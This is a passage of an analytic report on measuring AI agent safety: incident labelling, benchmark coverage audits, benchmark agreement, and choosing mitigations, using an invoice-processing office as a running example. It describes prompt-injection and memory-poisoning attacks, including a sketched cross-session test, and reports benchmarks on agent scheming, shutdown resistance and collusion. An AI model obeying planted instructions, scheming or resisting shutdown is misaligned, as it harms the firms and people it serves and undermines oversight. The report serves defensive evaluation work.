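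Before the current release, five reviewers from the Shanghai team checked all 1,000 cases. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict in only 5, but they changed at least one of the three labels in 129 of the unsafe cases, or about a quarter, even though an automatic filter had already checked those labels. The reviewers corrected 64 sources, 67 failure modes and 34 harms. Sources needed almost as many corrections as failure modes, which is odd because the students found sources much easier. Perhaps the program chose the source first and then wrote a story that didn't fully match it.

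### How often models choose the same labels

Hand labelling is slow, so many firms will want a model to do it. The table shows how often the students and several models matched the published labels. The models include the best small model from the original *AgentDoG* work and its successor from *AgentDoG 1.5*, both with about 4 billion parameters.

| Labeller | Test set | Source | Failure mode | Harm |
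|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, if labels are equally common | Either | 12.5% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | First release | 41.6% | 20.4% | 30.8% |
| *AgentDoG* | First release | 82.0% | 32.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Current release | 29.5% | 12.0% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Current release | 33.6% | 13.5% | 30.2% |
| *AgentDoG* | Current release | 46.8% | 16.5% | 40.6% |
| *AgentDoG 1.5* | Current release | 75.2% | 27.5% | 62.9% |
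| Three students | 50 cases from the current release | 84.7% | 67.3% | 84.7% |

Corrected for chance with the same rough assumption as before, the newer monitor's agreement on failure mode is still only about 0.22, compared with 0.65 for the students. The scores date from the first half of 2026, so the latest models may do better, but a firm should test them on its own cases before relying on their labels.

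The specialised monitors have an advantage in the test that they may not have in real use. The Shanghai team trained the original monitor on cases from the same kind of generator that produced the test. The test used different tools, so the monitor could not simply memorise them, but it could still learn how the generator tends to write a planted instruction. In both sample cases that the team published in full, the planted text sits in a field with a name such as "_hidden_command" or "_override_instruction", which a real attacker would be unlikely to use.

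The current release gives some evidence of this advantage. Its cases are longer, with dangers that take effect several steps after they enter, and most models do worse on it. Between the releases, GPT-5.2's accuracy at labelling the source fell by 12 percentage points, while the original monitor's fell by 35. The newer monitor regains most of the lost accuracy, but it was also trained on generated cases.

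To test whether the training carries over to real records, the team trained a small model on 2,000 generated cases. The model's accuracy on R-Judge, a test set of real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. That test covered only the verdict of safe or unsafe, and the team measured improvement on the three finer labels only on generated cases.

The reference labels for the first release seem less stable than a majority vote implies. Four models voted on each label, and people settled the ties. A label needs at least two of the four votes to win without a tie, so if voting had decided every case, the models would have matched the final labels at least 50% of the time on average. When three of those models were later tested, they matched the final failure mode in only 20.4%, 17.6% and 14.4% of cases. Even if the fourth had matched every time, the average would be 38%. Either people settled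 a large share of the labels, or the models answered differently when the wording of the task changed.

The mistakes also follow a pattern. In one case, an agent chose a malicious tool. All four models the team examined recognised that something unsafe had happened, but none picked the right failure mode. They chose broader labels instead, such as "unconfirmed or over-privileged action". A firm that used such a model to label its incidents would overcount missing confirmations and undercount malicious tools, even if it labelled more incidents.

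Some large models scored below random guessing. Qwen3.5-397B labelled only 7.7% of sources correctly, although it recognised 84% of malicious user requests. It seems to have favoured certain answers or given some in the wrong form. In another case, models answered "user input", which is the name of a group of sources, not one of the eight labels. A stricter answer format might easily fix mistakes like this one.

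A model can detect unsafe cases fairly well and still misdiagnose most of them. One version of the newer monitor was the team's best at telling safe cases from unsafe ones, with 78.4% accuracy, but it matched only 24.1% of the source labels and 9.5% of the failure mode labels. The team had not tuned it for these finer labels. For now, it would be reasonable to have a model find suspicious cases and a person label them.

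### Records with half of the labels

Most existing records were not designed to be labelled on several dimensions, and it is often too late to fill the gaps. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public collections of "skills", packages of instructions and code that users install to give agents new abilities. After removing duplicates and items with conflicting verdicts, they had 7,505 malicious skills. They converted the original collectors' labels for attack type and impact to a common vocabulary, and did not ask a model to guess missing labels.

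The following counts come from their totals:

| | Impact label | No impact label |
|---|---|---|
| Attack label | 1,888 | 3,095 |
| No attack label | 240 | 2,282 |

Only a quarter of the skills have both labels. Security researchers usually collect malicious code to detect it, and they can recognise an attack without knowing what it did to anyone. Many of the skills were also written for tests, so they may have had no victim.

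Even the complete pairs are less informative than they seem. Attacks that deliver or run code most often go with "unauthorised code execution or system control" (489 skills), and attacks that steal data most often go with disclosure of sensitive data (345). In each pair, the impact nearly restates the attack. Both impacts are effects on the system, so they don't show whether anyone lost money or privacy. Wang and colleagues rightly describe the attacks and impacts as occurring together, without claiming that one causes the other.

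The quarter with both labels may not represent the rest, either, because the original collections concentrate on different attacks. One collection supplied 2,755 of the 3,320 skills labelled as delivering or running code. A table of attacks against impacts would therefore partly reflect which collectors kept fuller records.

### Adding the person harmed

Incident reports contain information that a malicious file cannot, such as who was harmed. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classifies 499 publicly reported incidents by the harm, the failure that led to it and the people affected, using 41 types of harm and 14 failure modes. The study covers generative AI in general, so few of the incidents may involve agents.

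They allowed each incident up to two harms, up to two affected groups and as many failure modes as applied. In case B, this would let an analyst record both the firm, which lost money, and the contractor, who went unpaid. But the totals add up to more than the number of incidents, and it is harder to tell which failure led to which harm.

Two researchers practised together on a tenth of the incidents, labelled the rest separately and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. This probably improved the final labels, but the consensus doesn't show how often two people would have agreed without discussion.

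The most useful finding depends on having several labels for each incident. Most incidents arose from the way people used the system, and malicious use was a common cause, but the harm usually reached people other than the user. An earlier analysis, which used language models to label 639 incidents involving AI more broadly, found that most harmed the user. The two analyses covered different kinds of AI and used different labelling methods, so it isn't clear how much of the contrast is real. If it is real, warnings to users will do little for many of the victims, who may never see the product.

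Some of the recorded harms are partly guesses, because the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome when it was unclear from a report whether anyone had suffered. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and the researchers labelled the case as if the decision had been wrong. This approach keeps potentially serious cases in the data, but a count of harms then includes some that may never have happened. A separate yes-or-no label for whether the harm occurred would distinguish confirmed harms from assumed ones.

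Datasets like this one are also difficult to combine with others, even when they use the same terms. Li and colleagues count malicious use as a failure mode, while *AgentDoG* counts a malicious request as a source. Adding up the "failure modes" from both would mix people's misuse of the system with the system's own errors. Before merging two datasets, an analyst has to compare how they define their dimensions as well as what they call their labels.

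## Checking what a test set covers

The invoice office can label its tests as it would incidents, by source, failure mode and harm, then lay them out on a grid to find combinations that no test covers. Suppose 55 of its 60 tests hide an instruction in a document. At most five tests could then catch Case B, the payment to the wrong namesake, even though a total of 60 sounds reassuring.

An audit of coverage takes four steps:

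1. Choose a grid, which fixes the kinds of gap the audit can find.
2. Map each test to a cell under a written rule, including a rule for tests that only touch on a cell.
3. Count the cells that have a test. Their share of the grid is the *coverage*.
4. Vary the count by changing the rules within reason, and see which conclusions survive.

Auditors can easily skip the last step, because the third already gives them a percentage to report.

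### Six cells and 409 attack types

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues carried out such an audit at the security company Palo Alto Networks and published it in May 2026 as *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. They had a language model extract every named attack from 932 research papers. Merging duplicates was a large part of the work, since one well-known attack appeared under 29 names. They sorted the remaining 2,521 distinct attacks into a list of 507 attack types. The list includes 106 types that none of the papers mention, which the team added from other security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do.

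The rows of the grid are four attacker goals based on STRIDE. The columns are six techniques, each defined by the defence it gets around. The table shows how many attack types fall in each cell. A cell is in bold if at least one of three main benchmarks (published test sets) covers it, and an asterisk marks partial coverage.

| Attacker's aim | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images or sound | Planting text in outside content | Tampering with the model's workings | Total |
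|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | **78*** | **108** | **125** | **53*** | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| Hijacked tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 | 68 |
| Stolen data | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 | 35 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |
| Total | 110 | 122 | 132 | 61 | 49 | 33 | 507 |

A cell gets full coverage if a benchmark has at least five methods for it or a set of tests devoted to it, and partial coverage if a benchmark has one to four methods for it. HarmBench, which uses 18 methods to try to get harmful text out of a model, accounts for the four bold cells in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo account for the other bold cells. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which a tool returns text with a planted instruction, and AgentDojo has 629 such cases in simulated email, banking, travel and office work. The team checked three more benchmarks, which added no new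 cells.

Coverage is therefore 6 of 24 cells, or 25%. But the same six cells hold 409 of the 507 attack types, or 81%. Other counts from the same table give still other answers:

| What to count | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Cells with full coverage | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Cells that contain any attack type | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| Attack types in covered cells | 409 of 507 | 81% |
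| Attack types in cells with full coverage | 278 of 507 | 55% |
| Attackers' aims | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Techniques | 5 of 6 | 83% |

The two headline figures are both right because they measure different things. The first measures how many of the 24 combinations of aim and technique anyone has tested, and weights them all equally. The second measures how much of the published variety of attacks falls within the tested combinations. Iyer and colleagues prefer the first because the second reflects research attention rather than danger. Researchers have written far more about harmful text than about disrupted services, so a benchmark about harmful text automatically scores well on the second measure. This objection is fair, but equal weighting is also a choice, and it makes a combination with 125 known attack types count the same as one with none. Neither figure accounts for how often attackers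 use a technique or how much damage it does.

The 81% figure also overstates how thorough the testing is. An attack type counts as covered if it shares a cell with something a benchmark tests, even if no benchmark tests that type itself. HarmBench has 18 methods, and its four cells hold 364 attack types. If each method matches one type, HarmBench tests at most 5% of the types in those cells.

The 25% figure depends on how the auditors divided the grid into rows and columns. Suppose they split "harmful output" into two rows, such as dangerous instructions and abusive language, and HarmBench reached the same four columns in both. Coverage would rise to 10 of 30 cells, or 33%, without any new tests. Splitting the best-covered row can therefore raise the percentage, although Iyer and colleagues state that splitting rows or columns can only lower it. Their more important finding, that none of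 the six benchmarks tests for disrupted service, is firmer than any of the percentages because it holds however one groups the techniques.

### Two inconsistencies in the audit

In Iyer and colleagues' table, InjecAgent and AgentDojo occupy the same two cells, and HarmBench shares no cell with either. This contradicts their statement that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common and that none of them can check another's results. Anyone who wants a second opinion on a result from InjecAgent or AgentDojo can compare it with the other benchmark's result for the same combination.

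The other inconsistency is in the cell for data theft through planted text. The audit lists InjecAgent and AgentDojo as covering it, but the taxonomy has no attack types there and describes the cell as absent from the literature. InjecAgent, which came out in 2024, has 544 data-stealing cases.

The likely cause is that the team filed attacks and tests under different rules. It filed the agent benchmarks by the attacker's goal, so a planted instruction to steal data went under stolen data. For attack types, it counted anything that works by making the model act, such as calling a tool, as hijacking. Case C, in which hidden text makes the agent email customer records to a stranger, fits both descriptions. If the team had filed the tests the same way as the attacks, the data-stealing cases would have moved up a row and coverage would have been 5 of 24 cells, or 21%. The error is small, but auditors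 can avoid it by using one written rule to map both attacks and tests.

### What an empty cell means

An empty row in this audit means that none of the six benchmarks has a test there, though other benchmarks may. As evidence that disruption attacks work, Iyer and colleagues cite *BenchOverflow*, which measures how plain prompts can make models produce far too much text. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own collection of recorded agent attacks with eight earlier ones, and judged that RedCode, which is not one of the six benchmarks in the audit, at least partly covers resource exhaustion.

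King and colleagues also report that their own collection covers 14 of 25 threat categories (56%) from two OWASP lists. Three of those are covered only partly, and without them the figure is 44%.

Some gaps need only more test cases, but others need a new way of measuring. In one published attack, a model used up to 46 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) in its reasoning and still gave the right answer. In another, five requests a minute cut a service's capacity to 1%. All six benchmarks score only what a model writes or does, so they would pass a model that used 46 times as many tokens to reach a correct answer. If a supplier's document made the invoice agent do this, every payment would be correct and only the computing bill would show the problem.

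Iyer and colleagues show how to turn such a gap into a test plan. They take the cell for disruption through overriding instructions, list its 13 attack types, collect published results for them, and note what a tester would have to record to detect each one. This gives five measurements: the increase in tokens, the delay, the cost, the number of requests the service can still handle, and whether the answers are still correct.

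The invoice office should also note that the grid omits failures that no adversary deliberately triggered, because the language model that extracted the attacks had instructions to leave them out. Case B therefore has no cell, and a benchmark could cover all 24 cells without checking whether an agent asks which namesake the user means.

### Forty benchmarks for agents

A catalogue that Li and colleagues published in May 2026 starts from risks rather than attacks, so it has a place for Case B. It covers 40 benchmarks of agent behavior, found in a search that ended in March 2026. One of its ten risk categories is tool misuse, most commonly a wrong detail in a tool call, such as the wrong account for a transfer.

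The table shows how many benchmarks have each risk as a main target. The numbers add up to 49 because some benchmarks have more than one main target.

| Risk | Benchmarks | Example of what they test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse | 4 | Whether an agent carries out a malicious request |
| Prompt injection | 5 | Whether it obeys text planted in a web page |
| Tool misuse | 5 | Whether it causes damage through careless tool calls |
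| Goal misalignment | 4 | Whether it breaks rules to meet a performance target |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | Whether agents collude or leak data to one another |
| Memory and state | 7 | Whether poisoned records change later behaviour |
| Environment | 3 | Whether a household robot avoids physical hazards |
| Autonomy and control | 6 | Whether it resists being shut down |
| Privacy | 6 | Whether it exposes sensitive data |
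| Robustness | 0 | Whether it behaves the same way when a request is reworded |

The first author assigned the categories, and three language models then checked them for mistakes. The models flagged fewer than 1% of the entries, but Li and colleagues warn that this probably overstates reliability, because the models were shown the assigned categories.

Although nine benchmarks address multi-agent risk, none tests how an error cascades from one agent to the next, which is one of OWASP's ten agentic risks. All nine run in simulated settings with a fixed set of tools. The three benchmarks on environment cover only household hazards, so they leave out risks such as a tampered plugin. Of the seven on memory, six deal only with that topic, and all six involve hostile content. None checks whether an agent forgets a user's rule when software condenses its history, although *Lost in Context Compaction*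 and *Governance Decay* measured this in their own experiments.

The zero for robustness also depends on how one counts, because no benchmark has robustness as its main target but seven touch on it. Robustness failures include acting on invented facts, letting small errors grow over a long plan, and responding inconsistently to the same request. Li and colleagues suspect that such failures are among the most common in real use. If so, the lack of a dedicated robustness benchmark matters more to most firms than the lack of a test for an unusual attack.

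### Pressure from outside and from within

Li and colleagues also recorded what pushes the agent towards unsafe behaviour in each benchmark:

- hostile or misleading content in its surroundings (13 benchmarks)
- other agents (9)
- the task itself, for instance a target that the agent can reach only by breaking a rule (8)
- the agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or avoiding shutdown (6)
- a user with a harmful request (4)

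They conclude that the field leans heavily towards testing pressure from outside the agent. The number of benchmarks clearly supports this, since 26 of the 40 rely on users, surroundings or other agents. The number of test cases supports it less clearly. PropensityBench, one of the six benchmarks on agents' own tendencies, has 5,874 scenarios, while InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentHarm have 2,123 between them. An equal split is also not obviously the right goal. A firm whose agent reads strangers' invoices has good reason to test for planted text more than for scheming.

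A better reason for more tests of agents' own tendencies is that the existing results depend heavily on the test setup. In one of the six benchmarks, removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%, and closer oversight sometimes raised it. A benchmark can cover the "autonomy" row with one set of tools and still provide little evidence of how the agent behaves with another.

In 24 of the catalogue's 40 benchmarks, the score reflects only safety, not whether the agent does anything useful, so an invoice agent that refused every payment would get full marks.

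### Whether different benchmarks rank models alike

Gaps in coverage would matter less if a model that did well on one safety benchmark also did well on the rest. Li and colleagues checked whether this is so by comparing 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm uses openly malicious requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent use planted instructions, and ODCV-Bench gives the agent a target that is easiest to reach by breaking a rule. The table shows the rate of unsafe results for five of the models. Newer models have since replaced these five.

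| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

To summarise the agreement, they used Kendall's W. Each benchmark ranks the models, and the analyst adds up each model's ranks. If the benchmarks agree, some models get very low totals and others very high ones. If they don't, the totals bunch together. With *m* benchmarks and *n* models, and leaving aside an adjustment for ties,

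W = 12*S* ÷ (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when all the totals are equal.

Li and colleagues got a W of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results. Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average, because some models come out ahead by luck, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than expected by chance. The p-value was 0.94, so unrelated rankings would produce a W at least this high 94% of the time. The comparison therefore shows no sign of agreement, but 11 models are too few to rule out a modest connection between the benchmarks.

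Four benchmarks are also a small sample of 40, and one of them, InjecAgent, barely ranks the models because 10 of the 11 tied at zero. Recalculating W from the published, rounded scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19 instead of 0.10, perhaps because ties were treated differently. Leaving out InjecAgent also gives 0.19, compared with an average of 0.33 for three unrelated rankings. The conclusion is the same in each case.

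The AgentDojo scores are a more serious concern. Three of the strongest models obeyed every planted instruction in AgentDojo and none in InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test for the same weakness. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% scores to capable agents following all instructions, including planted ones, and note that results were consistent across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. That would not explain the zeros on InjecAgent. A reversed AgentDojo scale would explain both sets of scores, and the results would be just as consistent. The team converted AgentDojo's security score by subtracting it from 1, so they could have reversed the scale by mistake, though nothing published shows that they did. If the scale were reversed, W would be about 0.56 and the rankings would agree considerably more than expected by chance. The finding of no agreement is therefore provisional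 until someone checks the original records.

The individual scores are still a reason for buyers to be cautious. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost equally well on AgentHarm, but Gemini broke rules to meet targets nearly twice as often. A firm that compared them only on malicious requests would have missed this difference.

### 194,955 questions and none on evading oversight

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models provides another grid, since it lists the capabilities and tendencies that may create systemic risk. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, mapped 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks to 22 categories based on the Code. They used a language model to do the mapping, after checking it against experts' labels for 597 questions.

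Five categories had no questions at all:

- evading human oversight
- self-replication or self-improvement
- AI research and development
- collusion with other AI systems
- conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems

Autonomy had five questions, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities had 17. More than 100,000 questions went under the tendency to hallucinate.

These numbers reflect the choice of benchmarks more than the state of testing. The six are MMLU, BBQ, Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Their questions cover academic subjects, common sense, social stereotypes and popular misconceptions, and none of the six tests agents. An exam question can't show whether a model would copy itself to another server, so the zero for self-replication was predictable. The count of 17 questions on weapons also partly reflects the selection,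 because Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a specialised biosecurity test that they found OpenAI and Anthropic had both used.

Other researchers were already filling some of the gaps. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks on self-replication, was available when *Bench-2-CoP* came out in August 2025. The later catalogue by Li and colleagues lists it among six benchmarks on autonomy and control, and also includes several on collusion. *Bench-2-CoP* is still right that exam scores alone can't show that a developer complies, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for loss of control.

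The mapping rules matter even more here than in the attack audit. A factual question from MMLU counts as a test for hallucination if a wrong answer could look like a hallucination, so almost any exam would seem to test for it. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing an answer with making one up. They then combine the 22 categories into the Code's four specified risks, counting both hallucination and bias as harmful manipulation. This assigns 88% of the questions to manipulation and 0.4% to loss of control. But only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Even the 844 questions on loss of control are mostly about misalignment, and many of those come from moral philosophy exams.

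### A dashboard with every column full

In September 2026, Emmerson and colleagues presented a public dashboard that grades models on the same four risks. It draws on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, chosen for their relevance to each risk, and had results for 18 models. All four risks are now covered, if a risk counts as covered when it has any test items. But the team says the evidence is uneven across the risks, which is easy to overlook when every box has a letter grade. Of 21 people surveyed after trying the dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

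The dashboard is more useful for showing how much can vary within a single covered cell. The team tested each item in several versions. They reworded it, changed its tone or framing, asked the model to reconsider its answer, and placed the request in a realistic work scenario with documents and a conversation history. Higher scores are safer, and users can see either a model's average score or its worst-case score, which uses the lowest result for each item.

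| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72 | 36 |

Across all 18 models, the worst-case score was 14 to 37 points below the average. Some drop is expected, because the lowest of several results can't be above their average, and adding more versions would tend to lower it further. Some versions also changed the question. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did. The differences between models are more informative than the drop itself. Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average as Gemma 4 31B, but its worst-case score was 14 points lower, so its safe behaviour depended more on the wording of the request. The catalogue lists no dedicated benchmark for this robustness problem.

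Compared with the reworded questions, realistic scenarios raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 85 to 91 but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 69 to 52. A firm therefore can't estimate how a model will perform in real working conditions by subtracting a fixed amount from its score on short, isolated questions. The firm has to test the model in a setting similar to its own.

### Tests that last longer than a session

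Two of the surveys seem to contradict each other about whether benchmarks cover memory. Chu examined ten security benchmarks and found that none tests attacks that carry over from one session to another or stay dormant until triggered. Li and colleagues, whose search ended at about the same time, list seven benchmarks for memory and state.

Li and colleagues and Chu differ partly because they mean different things by "benchmark". Li and colleagues include any study that tests agents for safety and gives enough data, code or detail for others to repeat it. One of their seven is MINJA, in which an attacker uses ordinary queries to slip false records into an agent's memory. The records got in 98% of the time, and the later attack worked in 77% of cases. Chu places the same study in the cross-session class but counts it as research on an attack. An attack paper shows that something can go wrong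 with the agents it examined. A standard benchmark, which Chu found missing, lets other people run the same test on a new agent and compare the results.

They also measure different properties. Memory is a component, while crossing sessions is a matter of timing, and a test can involve one without the other. Two of the seven, PoisonedRAG and SafeRAG, corrupt the collection of documents that a model searches, which can mislead the model within a single question. Another, Agent Security Bench, appears in both surveys. Li and colleagues can correctly count it under memory because it includes memory attacks, even though Chu records that all of its tests finish within one session.

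Chu's claim about dormant threats needs a similar qualification. The survey mentions BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for hidden triggers in language models, and places it in the dormant class. BackdoorLLM is not on the list of ten agent benchmarks, presumably because it tests models on their own. So there are tests for dormant triggers in a model, but no benchmark on Chu's list tests what an agent would do with its tools when a trigger fires.

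The newer collection by King and colleagues comes closer to a cross-session test, because some of its attacks use a poisoned memory file that takes effect when the agent reads it in a new session. But the detectors in the study judge each session separately, so they could easily miss an attack like Chu's refund fraud, in which each session looked routine on its own.

The invoice office could write a proper cross-session test itself. In the first session, a supplier's document would contain an instruction to remember that payments to a certain account need no approval. The tester would then run several ordinary sessions before submitting an invoice for that account. Chu recommends at least five changes of session between planting the instruction and the harm. The tester should check both whether the agent stored the instruction and whether it later paid without asking, because an agent that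 stored the instruction but happened not to use it would otherwise pass.

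## Choosing which mitigations come first

Once the invoice office has labelled its incidents and tested its agent, it has to decide what to fix first. A *mitigation* is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. An example with invented figures shows that how a firm groups its losses can change which mitigation looks most urgent.

| | Yearly loss | Mechanism | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
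| Case A: invoice fraud | 80,000 | Prompt injection | Money lost through a wrong payment |
| Case B: wrong namesake | 120,000 | Ordinary error | Money lost through a wrong payment |
| Case C: data leak | 150,000 | Prompt injection | Customers' loss of privacy, and its cost to the firm |

If an engineer sorts these losses by mechanism, prompt injection is the largest class at 230,000, which suggests buying a filter for planted text. A filter that stops half of that loss saves 115,000 a year. If the finance director sorts them by consequence, wrong payments are the largest class at 200,000, which suggests having a person confirm each payment. If confirmation stops 80% of that loss, it saves 160,000 a year, more than the filter does, even though wrong payments are the smaller class.

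The firm could also do both. In case A, half of the fraud gets past the filter and a fifth of that gets past the person, so a tenth of the loss remains. The savings are:

- Case A: 80,000 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 72,000
- Case B: 120,000 × 0.8 = 96,000
- Case C: 150,000 × 0.5 = 75,000

The total saving is 243,000. Adding the two separate savings would give 275,000, but that counts 32,000 twice because both measures act on case A. The calculation assumes that the filter and the person fail independently. If they tend to miss the same invoices, the total could be as low as 235,000. If they never miss the same one, it could reach 251,000.

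A better filter that stopped 80% of injection losses would save 184,000 and come before confirmation. The two measures save the same amount when the filter stops about 70%, so knowing how well the filter works matters more to the firm than knowing which class is largest.

### Why the largest class can mislead

Class totals depend on how finely the classes are split. Suppose the engineer divides prompt injection into text hidden in invoices and text hidden in other documents. The class of 230,000 becomes two classes of 80,000 and 150,000, both smaller than the wrong-payments class. The filter still saves 115,000, because relabelling the losses doesn't change what the filter stops. Firms should therefore compare mitigations by the loss each one prevents.

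The saving from a measure also depends on which measures the firm already has. Once people confirm payments, the filter saves only another 83,000. If the filter cost 90,000 a year, it would be worth buying on its own but not as a second measure. The firm has to redo the calculation after adding each measure, and it should include the staff time spent confirming payments as a cost.

Financial savings alone can't determine which mitigations come first. The firm's yearly losses don't include the harm to the contractor in case B, and an average can hide a rare but ruinous leak. A legal duty or a company's own safety threshold may also require a measure, however little money it saves.

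### Causes on one side, consequences on the other

A *bow-tie diagram* helps an analyst see which losses a measure can affect. It has one unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive measures go between the causes and the event, and recovery measures go between the event and its consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the diagram as a fault tree joined to an event tree, which traces what may follow from the event.

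For the invoice office, a bow-tie might contain the following:

| Part of the diagram | Contents |
|---|---|
| Causes | Planted text; two payees with the same name; an account number that the supplier mistyped |
| Preventive measures | Filter for planted text; rule to ask which namesake the user means; confirmation of payments |
| Central event | Money reaches an account that the firm did not mean to pay |
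| Recovery measures | Request to the bank to recall the payment; immediate payment of the right contractor |
| Consequences | The firm's lost money; the contractor's unpaid bill |

None of the preventive measures would reliably catch the mistyped account number, but recalling the payment might still get the money back. Recovery measures can work even when nobody foresaw the cause, which is a good reason to have at least one.

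Recalls also become less valuable as prevention improves. If they recovered 30% of wrong payments, they would save 60,000 a year on their own, but only 12,000 if confirmation had already cut the annual loss from 200,000 to 40,000. These figures are invented too.

As with fault trees, case C needs its own diagram, and the filter belongs in both that diagram and the one for payments. Someone who looked only at the payments diagram would count the 40,000 the filter saves there and miss the 75,000 it saves on leaks.

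Whether a measure is preventive or reactive depends on exactly how the central event is defined. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives an example in which the event is an AI model providing instructions for a bioweapon, and lists censoring the model's output as a reactive measure. But if censoring stops the instructions from reaching the user, it prevents the event. It would be reactive only if the event were the model generating the instructions.

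*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends bow-ties because they are simple and quick, but warns that they can oversimplify and may only record what people already know. The 2024 guide to risk sources adds that bow-ties, unlike System-Theoretic Process Analysis, leave out interactions between components.

### The numbers that developers lack

To calculate a risk from a bow-tie, an analyst needs to know how often each cause occurs and how likely each barrier is to work. *ReSonAte* (2021), which applies bow-ties to autonomous systems such as vehicles, lets both numbers change with conditions. This would also make sense for the office, where a manager may check payments less carefully at the end of the month. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly assigns a probability to each step leading to a failure.

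Developers often don't have these numbers. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents for users. Each developer drew a bow-tie diagram for a risk their team had tried to reduce. They could name plenty of controls but lacked reliable ways to tell whether those controls worked. They also tended to prioritize risks to product performance, user adoption or client needs over wider harms such as job losses.

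Many of the developers' controls made the agent less useful by restricting its freedom or limiting it to easier tasks. A calculation that includes only prevented losses would leave this out. All the developers worked at one company, so other firms may have better ways to test their controls.

The office can estimate the missing numbers itself by sending its agent a batch of invoices with planted text, with and without the filter, and by slipping some wrong payments into the manager's approval queue. Even rough ranges would help. If the filter stops 30% to 60% of injection losses, it saves between 69,000 and 138,000. If confirmation stops 60% to 90% of wrong payments, it saves between 120,000 and 180,000. The ranges overlap slightly, but confirmation would probably save more.

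### Coverage of threats to connected agents

When nobody knows how much loss a measure prevents, analysts may count how many threats it addresses. Acharya and Gupta did this in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (April 2026) for agents that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They divided the threats into seven categories containing 23 kinds of attack, and found that none of the 12 existing measures they compared covers more than 34% of the threats.

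| Measure | What it is | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MCPSecBench | Benchmark | 34% |
| MCP-Guard | Scanner that blocks malicious text | 30% |
| Enterprise security frameworks | Guidance | 30% |
| Zero trust principles | Guidance: verify every tool call and grant minimal access | 30% |
| Secure Tool Manifest | Signed tool descriptions with automated vetting | 26% |
| MCPS | Signed messages between agents and tools | 26% |
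| Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit | Software that restricts agents as they run | 26% |
| ETDI | Signed tool definitions with fixed versions and access rules | 22% |
| MCPGuard | Scanner that finds flaws but does not block attacks | 22% |
| MCP-SafetyBench | Benchmark | 17% |
| OWASP guidance | Guidance | 17% |
| MCP specification's principles | Guidance that developers may or may not follow | 9% |

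The percentages match shares of the 23 kinds of attack, so 30% is seven and 34% is eight. Acharya and Gupta explain the count only for a design of their own. Their comparison shows which categories each measure addresses, but not which attacks within those categories.

MCPSecBench, the measure with the highest coverage, tests whether attacks succeed but doesn't defend against them. Its results suggest that current protections work less than 30% of the time on average. A firm that ran it would learn where its agent is weak but would still have to fix the weaknesses. Only five of the 12 measures are technical defences that can block or restrict something while an agent runs, and the best of these has 30% coverage.

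Acharya and Gupta write that only enterprise frameworks and zero trust principles offer any protection against data leaking from one tool server to another, but their table also credits both benchmarks in that category. Mixing tests with defences may also explain this inconsistency, since a benchmark can only detect such a leak.

The 34% limit applies to single measures, but firms can combine them. MCP-Guard and ETDI have no category in common in the table, so together they would cover 12 of the 23 attacks, or 52%. If two measures covered the same 30% of attacks, combining them would not increase coverage, though the second might catch attacks that the first missed.

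Acharya and Gupta propose a four-layer design that would cover 91%. They acknowledge that this figure is theoretical, because they have not built or tested the design. The figures for existing measures have a similar weakness, because a measure counts as addressing an attack no matter how often it stops it.

All 23 attacks also involve an attacker, so the count doesn't include honest mistakes that a mitigation prevents. Payment confirmation saves the office 96,000 in case B, more than it saves in case A, but its coverage score would not reflect that saving.

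### Microsoft's recommendations

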